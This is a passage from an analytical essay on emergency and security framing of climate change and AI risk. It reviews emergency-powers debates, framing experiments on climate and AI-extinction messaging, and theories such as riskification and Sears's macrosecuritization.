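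These examples show that politicians spoke of a threatened way of life and passed harsher laws, but not that they were always trying to protect fossil fuels. The British act also covers railways and newspaper printing, and the government was also reacting to Black Lives Matter protests. The evidence on migration is weaker still. McLaren and Corry cite a finding that the largest emitters spend 2.3 times as much on their borders as on climate finance, but states had reasons to police borders long before anyone talked about climate migrants. The study also covers only Western countries, mostly those where climate policy is openly contested.

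The events of 2025 fit their argument better than most of their own examples. Trump treated a shortage of energy, mainly from fossil fuels, as the danger. In April he also ordered the attorney general to find and block state laws that might hinder energy production, which treated climate policy as part of the threat. A simpler explanation is that he had promised to help the coal and oil industries and used the quickest legal tools available. The two explanations are compatible, since a government may make such a promise popular by saying that a way of life is under threat.

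### The case for emergency rule

People who want governments to use emergency powers on climate argue that legislatures move too slowly for the problem. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a ten-year delay adds warming that a later government cannot easily reverse. Fossil fuel companies also have money to slow legislatures further.

The favourite precedent among advocates of emergency climate powers is the Second World War. American carmakers stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942, about ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and turned their factories over to tanks, aircraft and other military equipment. Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf examined the comparison in a 2013 paper in *Energy Policy*. They found useful lessons in how wartime governments raised money and organised labour, but thought the model had severe limits because it lacked democratic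 processes. Wartime governments also asked for sacrifices only until victory, when people expected to be able to buy cars again, whereas emissions have to reach zero and stay there.

The most ambitious argument for emergency rule comes from the political theorist Ross Mittiga, writing in the *American Political Science Review*. He argues that a government's legitimacy depends both on keeping people safe and on ruling in an acceptable way, for instance by holding elections and respecting rights. A government can do both in normal times, but the two may conflict in an emergency. During the pandemic, many people accepted severe limits on movement because they thought safety required them. Mittiga argues that climate change is a graver danger, so legitimacy may come to require a similarly authoritarian response. He presents this as a reason to act early, while governments can still avert disaster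 without authoritarian measures.

Mittiga's argument holds only if authoritarian measures would work and democratic ones would be insufficient, and neither condition is easy to establish in advance. A government that suspends elections to cut emissions may also use the suspension for other purposes. The energy emergency is a small example of the problem, because the official who decides that safety requires exceptional measures also decides what counts as safety. Mittiga's defenders can reply that he explains when such power would be justified, and that a false claim of emergency does not meet his test. That is a fair philosophical answer, but in the United States nobody has to pass such a test before declaring an emergency, and the courts may take more than a year to apply a much narrower one.

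### The case against it

Mike Hulme argued in a 2019 essay that emergency politics is dangerous even when the concern behind it is genuine. An emergency suggests a short, decisive effort, but societies will have to manage climate change for generations. Declaring an emergency also puts a single goal above all others. A government that judges every policy by its effect on emissions may neglect poverty, health or democracy, and can justify almost anything as a way to cut emissions.

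Campaigners reply that they do not want to suspend democracy. The Center for Biological Diversity asked Biden to use powers that Congress had already granted. Delay hurts the poor as well. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues found no undemocratic measures by councils, but councils had no emergency powers to abuse, so their record is weak evidence of what a national government would do. McLaren and Corry note that some emergency restrictions that governments introduced in the war on terror became permanent.

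Hulme and others also fear that an emergency would make drastic remedies look reasonable, above all solar geoengineering. In the version scientists discuss most, aircraft would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. Models suggest this could lower global temperatures quickly and at a low direct cost. It would not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic, and it could change weather patterns in ways that harm some regions. If governments stopped abruptly after years of spraying, temperatures would rise very fast.

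McLaren and Corry think that calls for urgency and the defence of a way of life could combine to favour spraying particles to cool the planet. Suppose a government feels that it must do something drastic about warming, but voters will not accept petrol rationing or limits on flying. Spraying might work quickly without either restriction. A few allied countries could also do it alone more easily than they could force everyone else to cut emissions.

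Those who want to keep the option open answer that it might prevent great suffering, especially among poor people in hot countries, and that scientists who study it usually see it as an addition to emissions cuts. Matt McDonald, who writes on ecological security, imagines governments using it with restraint to protect vulnerable people and ecosystems. McLaren and Corry accept that it could reduce harm and is worth researching. They also found little sign in 2023 that states were rushing to adopt it, so this part of their argument is a forecast. Avoiding the word "emergency" would not remove the risk, because a run of deadly heatwaves could still create demand for a quick fix.

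### What the legal record establishes

Biden's restraint did not prevent Trump from using emergency powers. The statutes already existed, and Trump had used the 1976 Act for his border wall before Biden took office. A climate declaration by Biden might still have made Trump's energy emergency easier to defend, because both treat a problem that built up over decades as an emergency. The Campbell ruling goes against that idea. It concerns only one section of one law, but judges who follow its reasoning could also restrict a president who wants to use emergency powers against climate change.

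Either side can use these powers. The clause that would have allowed Biden to suspend offshore oil production could also affect offshore wind farms, because the government issues their leases under the same act, as Columbia Law School researchers noted after Trump's declaration. Anyone who asks a president to read an emergency power broadly should expect that the next president may use the same reading for the opposite purpose.

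## Experiments: what security and emergency wording does to opinion and behaviour

Campaigners who ask councils and presidents to declare a climate emergency, and ministers who want generals to worry about the climate, expect their wording to change how people respond. Diplomatic records and council minutes are poor evidence of whether it does, because governments that choose alarming words usually have other reasons to act as well. Psychologists and political scientists therefore run experiments in which they write the words themselves and randomly assign who reads them.

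### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, people are randomly assigned to read different descriptions of the same problem and then answer the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, age and everything else, so if their answers differ, the cause is either the wording or chance. Councils that declared a climate emergency were never comparable in this way to those that did not.

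Researchers estimate the effect of a wording as the difference between the average answers of two groups shown different wordings. How much of that difference could be chance depends largely on the number of people. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 3 points with 500 people in each group, and about 1 point with 5,000. A small experiment that finds no effect therefore rules out only large effects.

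An average can also hide opposite reactions. Imagine that a security message raises support for a carbon tax by 6 points among the 60 per cent of people who accept climate science, and lowers it by 9 points among the other 40 per cent. The average effect is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 9 = 0, although the message changed support in both groups. Researchers can look for this by analysing subgroups, but each subgroup contains fewer people, so the estimates are less precise, and if researchers check enough subgroups, a few will differ by chance.

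The results also depend on which outcome an experiment measures. A message may make people feel afraid, agree that a tax is a good idea or promise to write to a politician, but these responses take almost no effort, so the same message may not persuade them to give up part of an evening to help.

### National security against public health

In December 2010, American researchers gave each of 1,127 people one of three news articles on climate change, all about 610 words long and with the same structure. One article described the risks to the environment, another to public health and the third to national security. All three also described the benefits of action. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful and on those that made them angry. The researchers had already sorted the readers into six groups, from the "Alarmed", who want action on climate change, to the "Dismissive",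 who reject the idea that it is real.

Readers of the health article reported the most hope and the least anger, and readers of the security article reported the reverse, although the differences in hope were only marginally significant. In the health group, 57 per cent of readers marked as hopeful a sentence about making towns easier to cross on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. The security article angered the two most sceptical groups, the "Doubtful" and the "Dismissive", more than either of the other articles did. Both groups lean conservative, and advocates had assumed that talk of national security would win over people like them.

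The two sentences that angered sceptical readers most were both about security. One reported that the Pentagon's latest strategy review had called global warming a "key issue" for national security. The other claimed that limiting warming was a "win-win" that would also make the country safer. The researchers suggested that sceptics may have felt the article was using a value they cared about to promote a cause they rejected, or may not have believed it.

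This result is weaker than it first appears. There were 352 sceptics across all three articles, so only about 110 would have read the one on security. The researchers wrote only that the security frame may "possibly boomerang". Clicking on a sentence also reveals little about what someone would vote for. The Alarmed also marked many sentences in the security article that made them angry, but they may have been angry about the danger rather than the article.

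Defenders of the military's role in climate policy claim that people who dismiss a campaigner will listen to a general. The experiment is relevant to this claim because sceptics got angry when they read that the Pentagon was worried. But they read the Pentagon's view second-hand, in an article that plainly favoured climate action, and the researchers named the messenger as one of the factors that might change the result. A retired admiral speaking to veterans in Virginia, for example, might get a better response.

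### The words "crisis" and "emergency"

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested the label alone by showing 2,333 participants Twitter news posts that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". They also varied whether the posts were about the effects of climate change, action against it or both. Each post had a headline, an image and the opening of a story under the Associated Press's name, because many people now get their news by skimming such posts.

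Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reported that the choice of term did not affect fear, hope, belief that people can solve the problem together, support for policies or intended political action. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. The subject of the posts mattered more. New Statesman (2021) reported that posts about the effects of climate change raised fear and lowered people's belief that they could do anything about it, compared with posts about action.

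Nearly 780 people saw each term. If their answers were as spread out as in the example above, the experiment could have missed an effect of one or two points on a 100-point scale. Later studies make a large effect even less likely. Danielle Goldwert and colleagues tested ten terms, including "global heating" and "climate emergency", on 6,132 people in two experiments, one of them across 63 countries, and reported the result in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024). In *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (The Conversation, 2024), researchers describe their survey of 5,137 Americans, who were less familiar with "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" than with "climate change", and less concerned about them. The newer terms did not increase people's sense of urgency or their willingness to support policies or act.

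In a 2020 study in Taiwan, the term "climate crisis" backfired among people with a conservative outlook, according to Grist. Feldman and Hart looked for a similar split by ideology but did not find one. The difference may be due to the country, the material or chance.

Replacing one word in a news post exposes readers to very little emergency framing. Darebin's residents heard "climate emergency" in a local campaign that also gave them arguments and something to demand of their council, and the experiments do not test such a campaign. But they do suggest that a council can remove the word "emergency" from its climate policy and keep the rest, as Port Macquarie-Hastings did, without making residents care less about the climate.

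### Eleven messages in 63 countries

The largest experiment tested much more than a new label. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, asked other researchers to propose messages or exercises that might increase support for climate action, and chose eleven of the 36 proposals. Between July 2022 and July 2023 they tested these on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A twelfth group, the control, read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

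Everyone then rated four statements about climate change and nine policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. At the end they could choose to do a tedious task. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page finished, up to eight. People could stop at any time, so the number of pages measures how much effort they would voluntarily make for the climate.

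| Outcome | Most effective message | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making its effects feel close to home | +2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult | +2.6 (2.0 to 3.2) |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | Frightening facts about the consequences | +12.1% (9.8 to 14.6) |
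| Pages of the tree-planting task (0–8) | None | No message beat the control |

Each range in brackets is a 94 per cent credible region, which has a 94 per cent chance of containing the true effect, given the researchers' statistical model.

Of the eleven messages, the frightening one is closest to the alarm that campaigners and journalists often raise. It told readers that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible", even within a young adult's lifetime. It increased sharing more than any other message and made even people who doubted climate change more willing to share, but its readers appear to have planted fewer trees than people who read a passage by Dickens instead.

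Three other messages also seemed to reduce tree planting: the letter to a child, the exercise that made climate change feel close, and an appeal to work together. All four took longer than the rest. Participants had signed up for a study of about 15 minutes, so some probably ran out of time or patience before the last task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, some of the negative effects remained, and five of the shorter messages appeared to increase tree planting. They had not planned this analysis and treat it as exploratory.

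Frightened readers may also have felt that a few trees were pointless against so large a danger. This explanation fits Feldman and Hart's finding that news about the effects of climate change lowers people's belief that they can help, but the experiment did not test it directly. It is less likely that agreeing to share a fact made people feel they had done their part, because within every group those who were willing to share also planted more trees.

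The messages did not increase tree planting, but the task made extra effort hard to detect because 53 per cent of people in the control group finished all eight pages, the maximum. The sharing result also needs some caution. The researchers left out the third of participants who did not use social media, and they analysed whether people said they would share the fact, which concerned eating less meat and dairy. The contrast between sharing and planting is real, but it compares saying one would share a fact with doing several minutes of dull work.

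With those reservations, the experiment reproduces on a small scale what happened in many institutions, where alarm spread easily but did little for the demanding part of the response. Sharing a frightening fact helps with attention, the first rung of the scale used here. The next rung requires people to do the work, and frightening them did not lead them to do more of it.

Average effects again hid a difference between groups. The frightening message reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate (up to 65 on the 100-point scale). The same message would have looked successful to a campaign that measured how often people shared it.

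### Way of life, the military and other people's alarm

Three of the other messages resemble moves politicians have made. One told people that climate change threatened their nation's way of life and that protecting the environment was patriotic. McLaren and Corry found opponents of climate policy making the reverse argument. Another showed the national flag and said that everyone "from scientists to experts in the military" agreed that climate change was real. Neither was the best message for any of the four outcomes, but both were among the five that appeared to increase tree planting once the researchers adjusted for time.

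The second of these only partly tests military messengers. It mentioned the military in half a sentence, next to scientists, national pride and a call for clean energy, so nobody can tell which part had an effect. Together with the anger seen in 2010, it gives little support to the idea that mentioning the armed forces moves the general public much. Officers may still persuade legislators, as they seem to have done in Congress in 2017, because a legislator can question them in person and needs an argument that will satisfy colleagues and voters.

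The third message was about the word "emergency". Participants guessed how many people in their country would agree that climate change is a global emergency, and then saw the figure from a large opinion survey, or a regional figure if there was no national one. The figure for the United States was 65 per cent. The researchers expected people to underestimate others' concern and to do more once they saw the survey figure. The correction changed neither their beliefs nor their support for policies.

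Perhaps most participants were already largely convinced. Average agreement with the four statements, which included "Climate change is a global emergency" and "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity", was 85.7 out of 100. Support for the nine policies averaged 72.2, and a majority backed them in every country. By the Copenhagen School's test, the public in these samples had largely accepted that there was a threat. But all nine policies were ordinary, such as carbon taxes, charging stations and laws to keep rivers clean. Nobody asked participants whether they would accept rationing or rule by decree, so the experiment cannot show how much they would support exceptional measures.

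*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which reports another tournament of this kind, found that some strategies did make people act, although telling them the size of their own carbon footprint did not. Experts have trouble predicting which messages will work. Academics predicted the US results of the 63-country test better than the public did on beliefs and policy support, but neither group could predict the effect on tree planting.

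### Headlines about AI and extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the best-known experiments on alarm about AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of human extinction draws public attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Critics argue that it does, and that this suits the companies responsible.

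Three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 included 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, which all warned of catastrophe from AI, all described its present harms or all praised its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed more in content than in tone. The control group read no headlines. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with the control group, in points on each scale.

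| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| Whether AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| How likely immediate harms are (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious immediate harms would be (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

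If extinction headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last four rows would be negative. Only one is negative, the May rating of how serious immediate harms would be, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The effect did not recur in the larger June sample. These results are evidence against the distraction argument for ordinary readers. The argument could still be true of newspaper editors or legislators, who have limited time and must choose between subjects.

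The five headlines moved people's view of existential risk by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Even after reading them, people thought extinction improbable. They thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, but rated the two about equally serious if they happened.

The first two experiments also asked about a petition for responsible AI development, and the second asked about support for AI policies, so they could have tested action as well as attention. The article focuses on how people rated the risks and does not report whether the headlines led more of them to sign.

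### Which AI messages people find compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want the public to demand regulation of AI, including of its most extreme risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they tried to find out which arguments would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling from each set.

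Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Its best result was fourth of six, among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons did moderately well overall and appealed mainly to the oldest respondents and Trump voters.

This method makes people choose, so they can't call everything important. But it measures which messages people prefer, and a message's rank doesn't show whether it changes anyone's mind. With only three messages on each theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a whole theme's score. Mental health scored much worse because of a single line about an AI therapist. A ranking therefore can't establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

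They suggest that it did poorly because reminders of death put people on the defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. They did not measure any of these in their test. A simpler explanation, consistent with what Hoes and Gilardi found, is that people prefer messages about things they expect to happen.

Even the successful themes may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

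### How the climate and AI results compare

On both climate change and AI, people respond more to what feels close. Making climate change feel local strengthened belief more than any other message, and jobs and children ranked above extinction in the AI ranking. Widespread agreement with an alarming statement is also weak evidence that people prioritise the problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the wording of that May's statement, though only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. But in a June 2025 survey of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

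Security language may divide people differently on climate change than on AI. An article about climate and national security angered sceptics who leaned conservative, while AI messages about weapons appealed to Trump voters. One possible reason is that conservatives already saw climate change as their opponents' cause in 2010, whereas fewer people had taken sides on AI by 2025. Another is that nobody needs persuading that weapons are a security matter. The studies measured different things 15 years apart, and no one has properly tested either explanation.

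Neither AI experiment reports what happens when alarmed people have to give up time or money, and neither varies the word "emergency", although the climate evidence is most informative on these points. If AI resembles climate here, extinction warnings would spread well but do little to support the work that follows, though this is a guess based on a different subject. Both sets of AI data predate 2026, when Sanders called AI a national emergency, so the public may now find such warnings more familiar or more credible.

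### From an online survey to a decision

Most of these experiments measured reactions within minutes of a single message, but people hear about a climate emergency for years. Repetition might slowly build support for action, or it might make some people stop listening, as Axios noted of the crisis terms. Finding that one post has no effect doesn't rule out either possibility.

Participants also read each message without seeing any opposing argument. A later American experiment tested four arguments for climate action, one of them about national security, alongside a message denying climate change. The four arguments had little or no effect on people's beliefs, but the denial message lowered belief in climate change, especially among conservatives. Arguments that look promising when tested alone may therefore achieve less in a real dispute, and AI regulation also has opponents who argue back.

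The samples are better suited to measuring the effect of a message than to describing a country. Vlasceanu and colleagues recruited about four fifths of their participants through online platforms. They excluded 24,487 of the 83,927 people who finished the study, mostly for failing attention checks or getting the practice version of the tree task wrong. These exclusions make the data cleaner, but people who skim are a large part of the audience for any real warning.

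Another difficulty is that the public seldom makes the decision. No researcher can assign the Security Council's ambassadors to different wordings. Voters may influence them, but only through several steps, each of which can fail. Wynes, Kotcher and Donner (2021), in *Can citizen pressure influence politicians’ communication about climate change?*, ran a field experiment on one such step. They note that citizens can vote, protest or contact officials, but that it is unclear how effectively each changes what elected officials do.

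## Why exceptional measures did not follow: the rival explanations

Experiments can show how people react to a warning, but not why governments that accepted the warning did so little out of the ordinary. Ole Wæver saw this as a problem for his own theory. *Emergency measures* (McDonald, 2024) notes his observation that leaders had called climate change a threat and audiences had accepted this, but no emergency measures had followed.

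Scholars disagree about why exceptional measures did not follow, and some deny that anything failed. All their explanations fit the absence of such measures, so choosing between them requires working out what else we would expect if each were true and comparing that with the record.

### Treating climate change as a risk

The international relations scholar Olaf Corry argues that talk of risks follows a different logic from talk of threats, and he calls the logic of risk riskification. His *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) defines a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible. An arsonist is a threat the police can arrest, whereas a street of wooden houses is a risk that residents can only reduce by changing the street, for instance with sprinklers and a stricter building code. Corry criticises scholars who claimed that politicians had securitized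 climate change, because he thinks much of what they described was riskification.

On the riskification view, scholars looking for emergency decrees found plans instead because officials had been practising risk management all along. The theory predicts long time horizons, measures within ordinary law and more attention to one's own weaknesses than to an enemy. The Pentagon's documents fit this closely, since they show officials surveying bases for vulnerability and preparing for sea levels expected decades later. The Security Council's 2021 draft resolution also called mainly for planning and analysis.

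But the war on terror relied on the language of risk too. McDonald quotes Vice President Dick Cheney, who wanted the government to treat even a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as a certainty. Leaders defended the invasion of Iraq as a way to prevent a possible future threat. Corry himself has since warned, with Hobson in *Existential security* (2023), that because risks are uncertain and distant, a government that treats them as security matters may end up applying exceptional measures more widely. Riskification describes what the Pentagon did about climate change, but it does not explain why one risk led to surveys of military bases and another to war.

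The theory also implies permanent changes, but many of the changes made were easy to reverse. The Pentagon cancelled climate programmes in 2025, and some councils dropped their emergency plans. Emissions are the main condition that makes climate harm possible, but the Pentagon's 2014 roadmap left them to another document, and the department mostly managed its own exposure.

### Climatization and the uses of a blocked debate

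Angela Oels, who studies climate politics, described the climatization of the security field, a change in which security institutions apply their existing practices to climate change and also adopt practices from climate policy. One example is defence ministries taking up disaster management.

Maertens (2021), in *Climatizing the UN Security Council*, looked for four signs of this in the Council's debates up to July 2020:

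- members keep putting climate change on the agenda
- they tell the Council that it has a responsibility to respond
- climate scientists, activists and the most exposed states get a larger role
- members propose climate policies as a way to keep the peace

She found all four. Fifty-five states took part in the 2007 debate and 75 in the January 2019 debate, although only 20 did in 2018. In 2019 the World Meteorological Organization addressed the Council for the first time. Several governments campaigned for elected seats partly on climate change, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, with about 110,000 inhabitants, credited its election to its views on the subject. During a debate on hunger in April 2020, Russia's representative complained that climate change was "very trendy now" and that members were tempted to insert it everywhere.

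This helps explain why governments kept returning to the Council even though it kept refusing them. They gained attention, votes and a voice for their experts even when it adopted nothing. Climatization also predicts that the subject will persist after a defeat, and mission mandates did continue to mention climate change after the 2021 veto. But most of Maertens's evidence concerns who spoke and what they said, and a ministry could show all four signs without changing its decisions.

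In *The Securitisation of Climate Change*, Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann sort warnings into six kinds, according to whether they concern a territory, individuals or the planet, and whether they present climate change as a security threat or as a risk. They compare two countries with ambitious climate policies, Germany and Mexico, with two laggards, the United States and Turkey. Each pair has one industrialised country and one emerging economy, so wealth alone cannot account for a difference between the pairs.

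Their scheme suggests that the response depends partly on what a speaker wants to protect. A warning about territory naturally leads to protecting bases and borders, whereas a warning about the planet leads to cutting emissions. The American military documents were mostly about the country's own territory and interests, and most of the money in the Pentagon's climate budget went to bases. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (2013), an earlier paper from the same project, raises the worry that security language may help armed forces justify larger budgets without addressing the causes of warming. However, climate change was too small an item in the Pentagon's budget to have expanded it much.

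The European Union may be the best case for the view that security language led to lasting ordinary policy. The political scientist Claire Dupont argued in 2019 that the EU had collectively securitized climate change. Its climate laws are also much harder to reverse than an American president's order. But the EU agreed on its emissions trading scheme in 2003, before its leaders said much about climate and security. McDonald adds that European governments in those years rarely if ever used security to justify their climate targets. Floyd's test requires the actor to justify a change by pointing to the threat, so those targets would not count as securitization.

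### No enemy, slow harm and costly remedies

In 1990, seventeen years before the Council first debated climate change, the American political scientist Daniel Deudney argued against linking the environment to national security. He pointed out that military threats usually come from foreigners who intend harm, while people mostly damage the environment unintentionally, often in their own country. He also argued that armies are secretive, hierarchical and designed for destruction, which makes them poorly suited to changing how a society produces energy. Finally, he feared that appeals to national security would encourage nationalism, when environmental problems require international cooperation.

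If Deudney was right, armed forces could do little about climate change beyond protecting themselves, and a search for enemies would divide states. The Pentagon's record broadly fits the first prediction. On the second, some speakers in the 2007 debate did try to identify enemies. Maertens quotes Tuvalu's delegate, who said his people faced "a chemical war of immense proportions", fought with chimney stacks and exhaust pipes. Namibia's delegate compared the effects of emissions to low-intensity biological or chemical warfare. On this description, the aggressors were the large emitters, several of which could veto any Council action.

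McDonald mainly compares how the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia treated climate change and terrorism after September 2001. President Bush's 2002 security strategy mentioned climate change only in passing. The British and Australian defence papers of 2003 did not mention it, though the Australian paper had a full chapter on terrorism. In October 2001, nearly 90 per cent of Americans supported military action in Afghanistan. The three governments went on to fight in Afghanistan and Iraq, expand surveillance and restrict civil liberties.

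McDonald also suggests that comparable climate measures could include an international ban on fossil fuels, large-scale solar geoengineering, sanctions or force against heavy emitters, or a new institution able to enforce climate promises. None of the three governments argued for anything of the kind in the early 2000s, so their publics had nothing to reject. Leaders later used stronger language. The Biden administration's 2022 security strategy, for example, called climate change potentially existential for all nations. But leaders still did not ask for exceptional measures.

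McDonald lists several differences that could explain the contrast. Terrorist attacks are immediate and local, while climate damage is slow and spread out. The United States believed it could act against terrorists with the means it had, but no country can stop global warming alone. Leaders also thought cutting emissions would hurt their economies.

Climate change has no enemy, does its harm slowly and is expensive to remedy, so it cannot show which of these matters most, though other cases help a little.

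| Issue | Enemy who intends harm | Sudden harm | Remedy disrupts the economy at home | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism after 2001 | Yes | Yes | Little | Wars, detention without trial, wider surveillance |
| COVID-19 in 2020 | No | Yes | Severely | Lockdowns |
| Damage to the ozone layer in the 1980s | No | No | Little | A treaty to phase out the chemicals |
| Climate change | No | No | Severely, in many leaders' view | Ordinary policy, which varies widely |

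McLaren and Corry point out that COVID-19 counts against the idea that exceptional measures require an enemy. The pandemic also shows that governments will close much of their own economies when people are dying and a lockdown may save lives within weeks. Sudden harm is the only factor in the table that exceptional measures consistently followed in these four cases. But four cases are few, and some of the entries are debatable, since President Macron spoke of the virus as an enemy and floods and heatwaves are also sudden.

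Sudden climate disasters have done little to change policy. McDonald notes that the United States and Australia have suffered many natural disasters without treating any of them as a turning point, partly because scientists could not definitively blame climate change for a particular flood or fire. So the speed of the harm may matter less than whether people can trace it to its cause.

The ozone treaty shows that governments can act effectively against slow harm without an enemy. Industry could replace the chemicals at fairly low cost, so governments did not need emergency powers. This suggests that the cost of the remedy matters at least as much as the lack of an enemy. Dyer (2015), in *Security Politics and Climate Change*, sees an obvious tension between climate security and national economic security, which he thinks people broadly understand but do not readily admit into policy debates.

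If cost were the main obstacle, governments would object less as clean energy became cheaper. But the Trump administration has promised companies money to abandon offshore wind projects, so it is not opposing them just to save money.

McDonald favors an explanation based on ideology, meaning leaders' beliefs and commitments. Bush accepted the cost of two wars but rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, as too expensive. Australia's prime minister, John Howard, also refused to join. Leaders' beliefs thus influenced which costs they were willing to accept.

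The British case fits the ideological explanation less well. Tony Blair's government supported Kyoto and raised climate change at the Security Council in 2007, but like Bush's and Howard's governments, it adopted no exceptional climate measures. Ideology can explain why some governments had weaker climate policies than others, but it explains less well why governments that disagreed about climate change all kept to ordinary policy.

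### Sears on great-power rivalry

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. He defended his dissertation on the question at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023). He died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, before he could turn the dissertation into a book.

Sears used the concept of macrosecuritization, securitization on behalf of a group larger than a state, in his case humanity. He argued that because no world government can declare an emergency for everyone, the great powers decide together whether macrosecuritization happens. Their leaders hear competing arguments that humanity is in danger, so states should restrain themselves together, and that the nation is in danger from a rival, so it should become stronger. Macrosecuritization fails when leaders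 fear the rival more than the shared danger.

The memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* reproduces the dissertation's abstract, which lists three influences on which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the groups making the case within each country, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. Sears studied three cases in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and artificial intelligence from 2014.

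Sears also compared a wider set of ten cases, listed in *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies his work to AI. The essay counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. Climate change appears twice, as "global warming" and "climate emergency", and neither is among the successes. Sears's thesis therefore covers climate change, but his most detailed evidence comes from other subjects.

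His definition of failure is also stricter than the Copenhagen School's. According to the essay, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents something as a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to reduce or neutralise the threat. By this test, a government that ruled by decree and achieved nothing would have failed, although the Copenhagen School would count this as a successful securitization. The definition makes the thesis more relevant to policy but harder to test. If researchers judge whether the great powers agreed by whether they acted, agreement will always seem to explain action, so they need to measure agreement separately, for example from leaders' private papers.

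In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his friend and colleague, Belfield (2023) questions some of the classifications. He asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, given that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests adding the limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which he considers an excellent example of great-power cooperation. If biological weapons count as a failure and missile defences as a success, the number of successes stays the same, but the reasons for them may change.

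Both agreements date from the Cold War, so rivalry alone does not prevent cooperation. Sears could reply that cooperation depends on how stable the balance of power is, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were fairly evenly matched. That is reasonable, but researchers then have to judge which periods were stable without first looking at whether the rivals agreed.

The thesis predicts more action on climate when the great powers have less to fear from one another. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, when the Cold War had ended and no state could match the United States. This fits the thesis, although neither treaty was an exceptional measure. Russia cast its veto in December 2021, ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine, which also fits. But when Bush abandoned Kyoto in March 2001, he objected that it would harm the American economy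 and that it exempted large developing countries, including China. He was complaining partly about economic competition, and did not express fear for the country's survival.

### Lock-in, and the doubtful claim to speak for humanity

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the atomic bomb, builds on Sears but puts more weight on timing. When scientists invented the bomb, leaders did not agree that it endangered humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded that it needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time more people recognised the danger, governments had built their defence policies around the weapons, and giving them up had become difficult.

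The article adds that nuclear deterrence probably makes major wars less frequent but much worse if they happen. This can look attractive to whoever is in office, because each leader faces a fairly small risk and can leave the rest to successors. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 4 per cent over a four-year term but about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

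Climate change is similar in that countries had built their economies on fossil fuels before most people understood the danger. But warming is already happening and gets worse with continued emissions, whereas a nuclear war may never come. The article itself applies the argument to solar geoengineering, which might tempt governments to keep emitting carbon dioxide until a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying.

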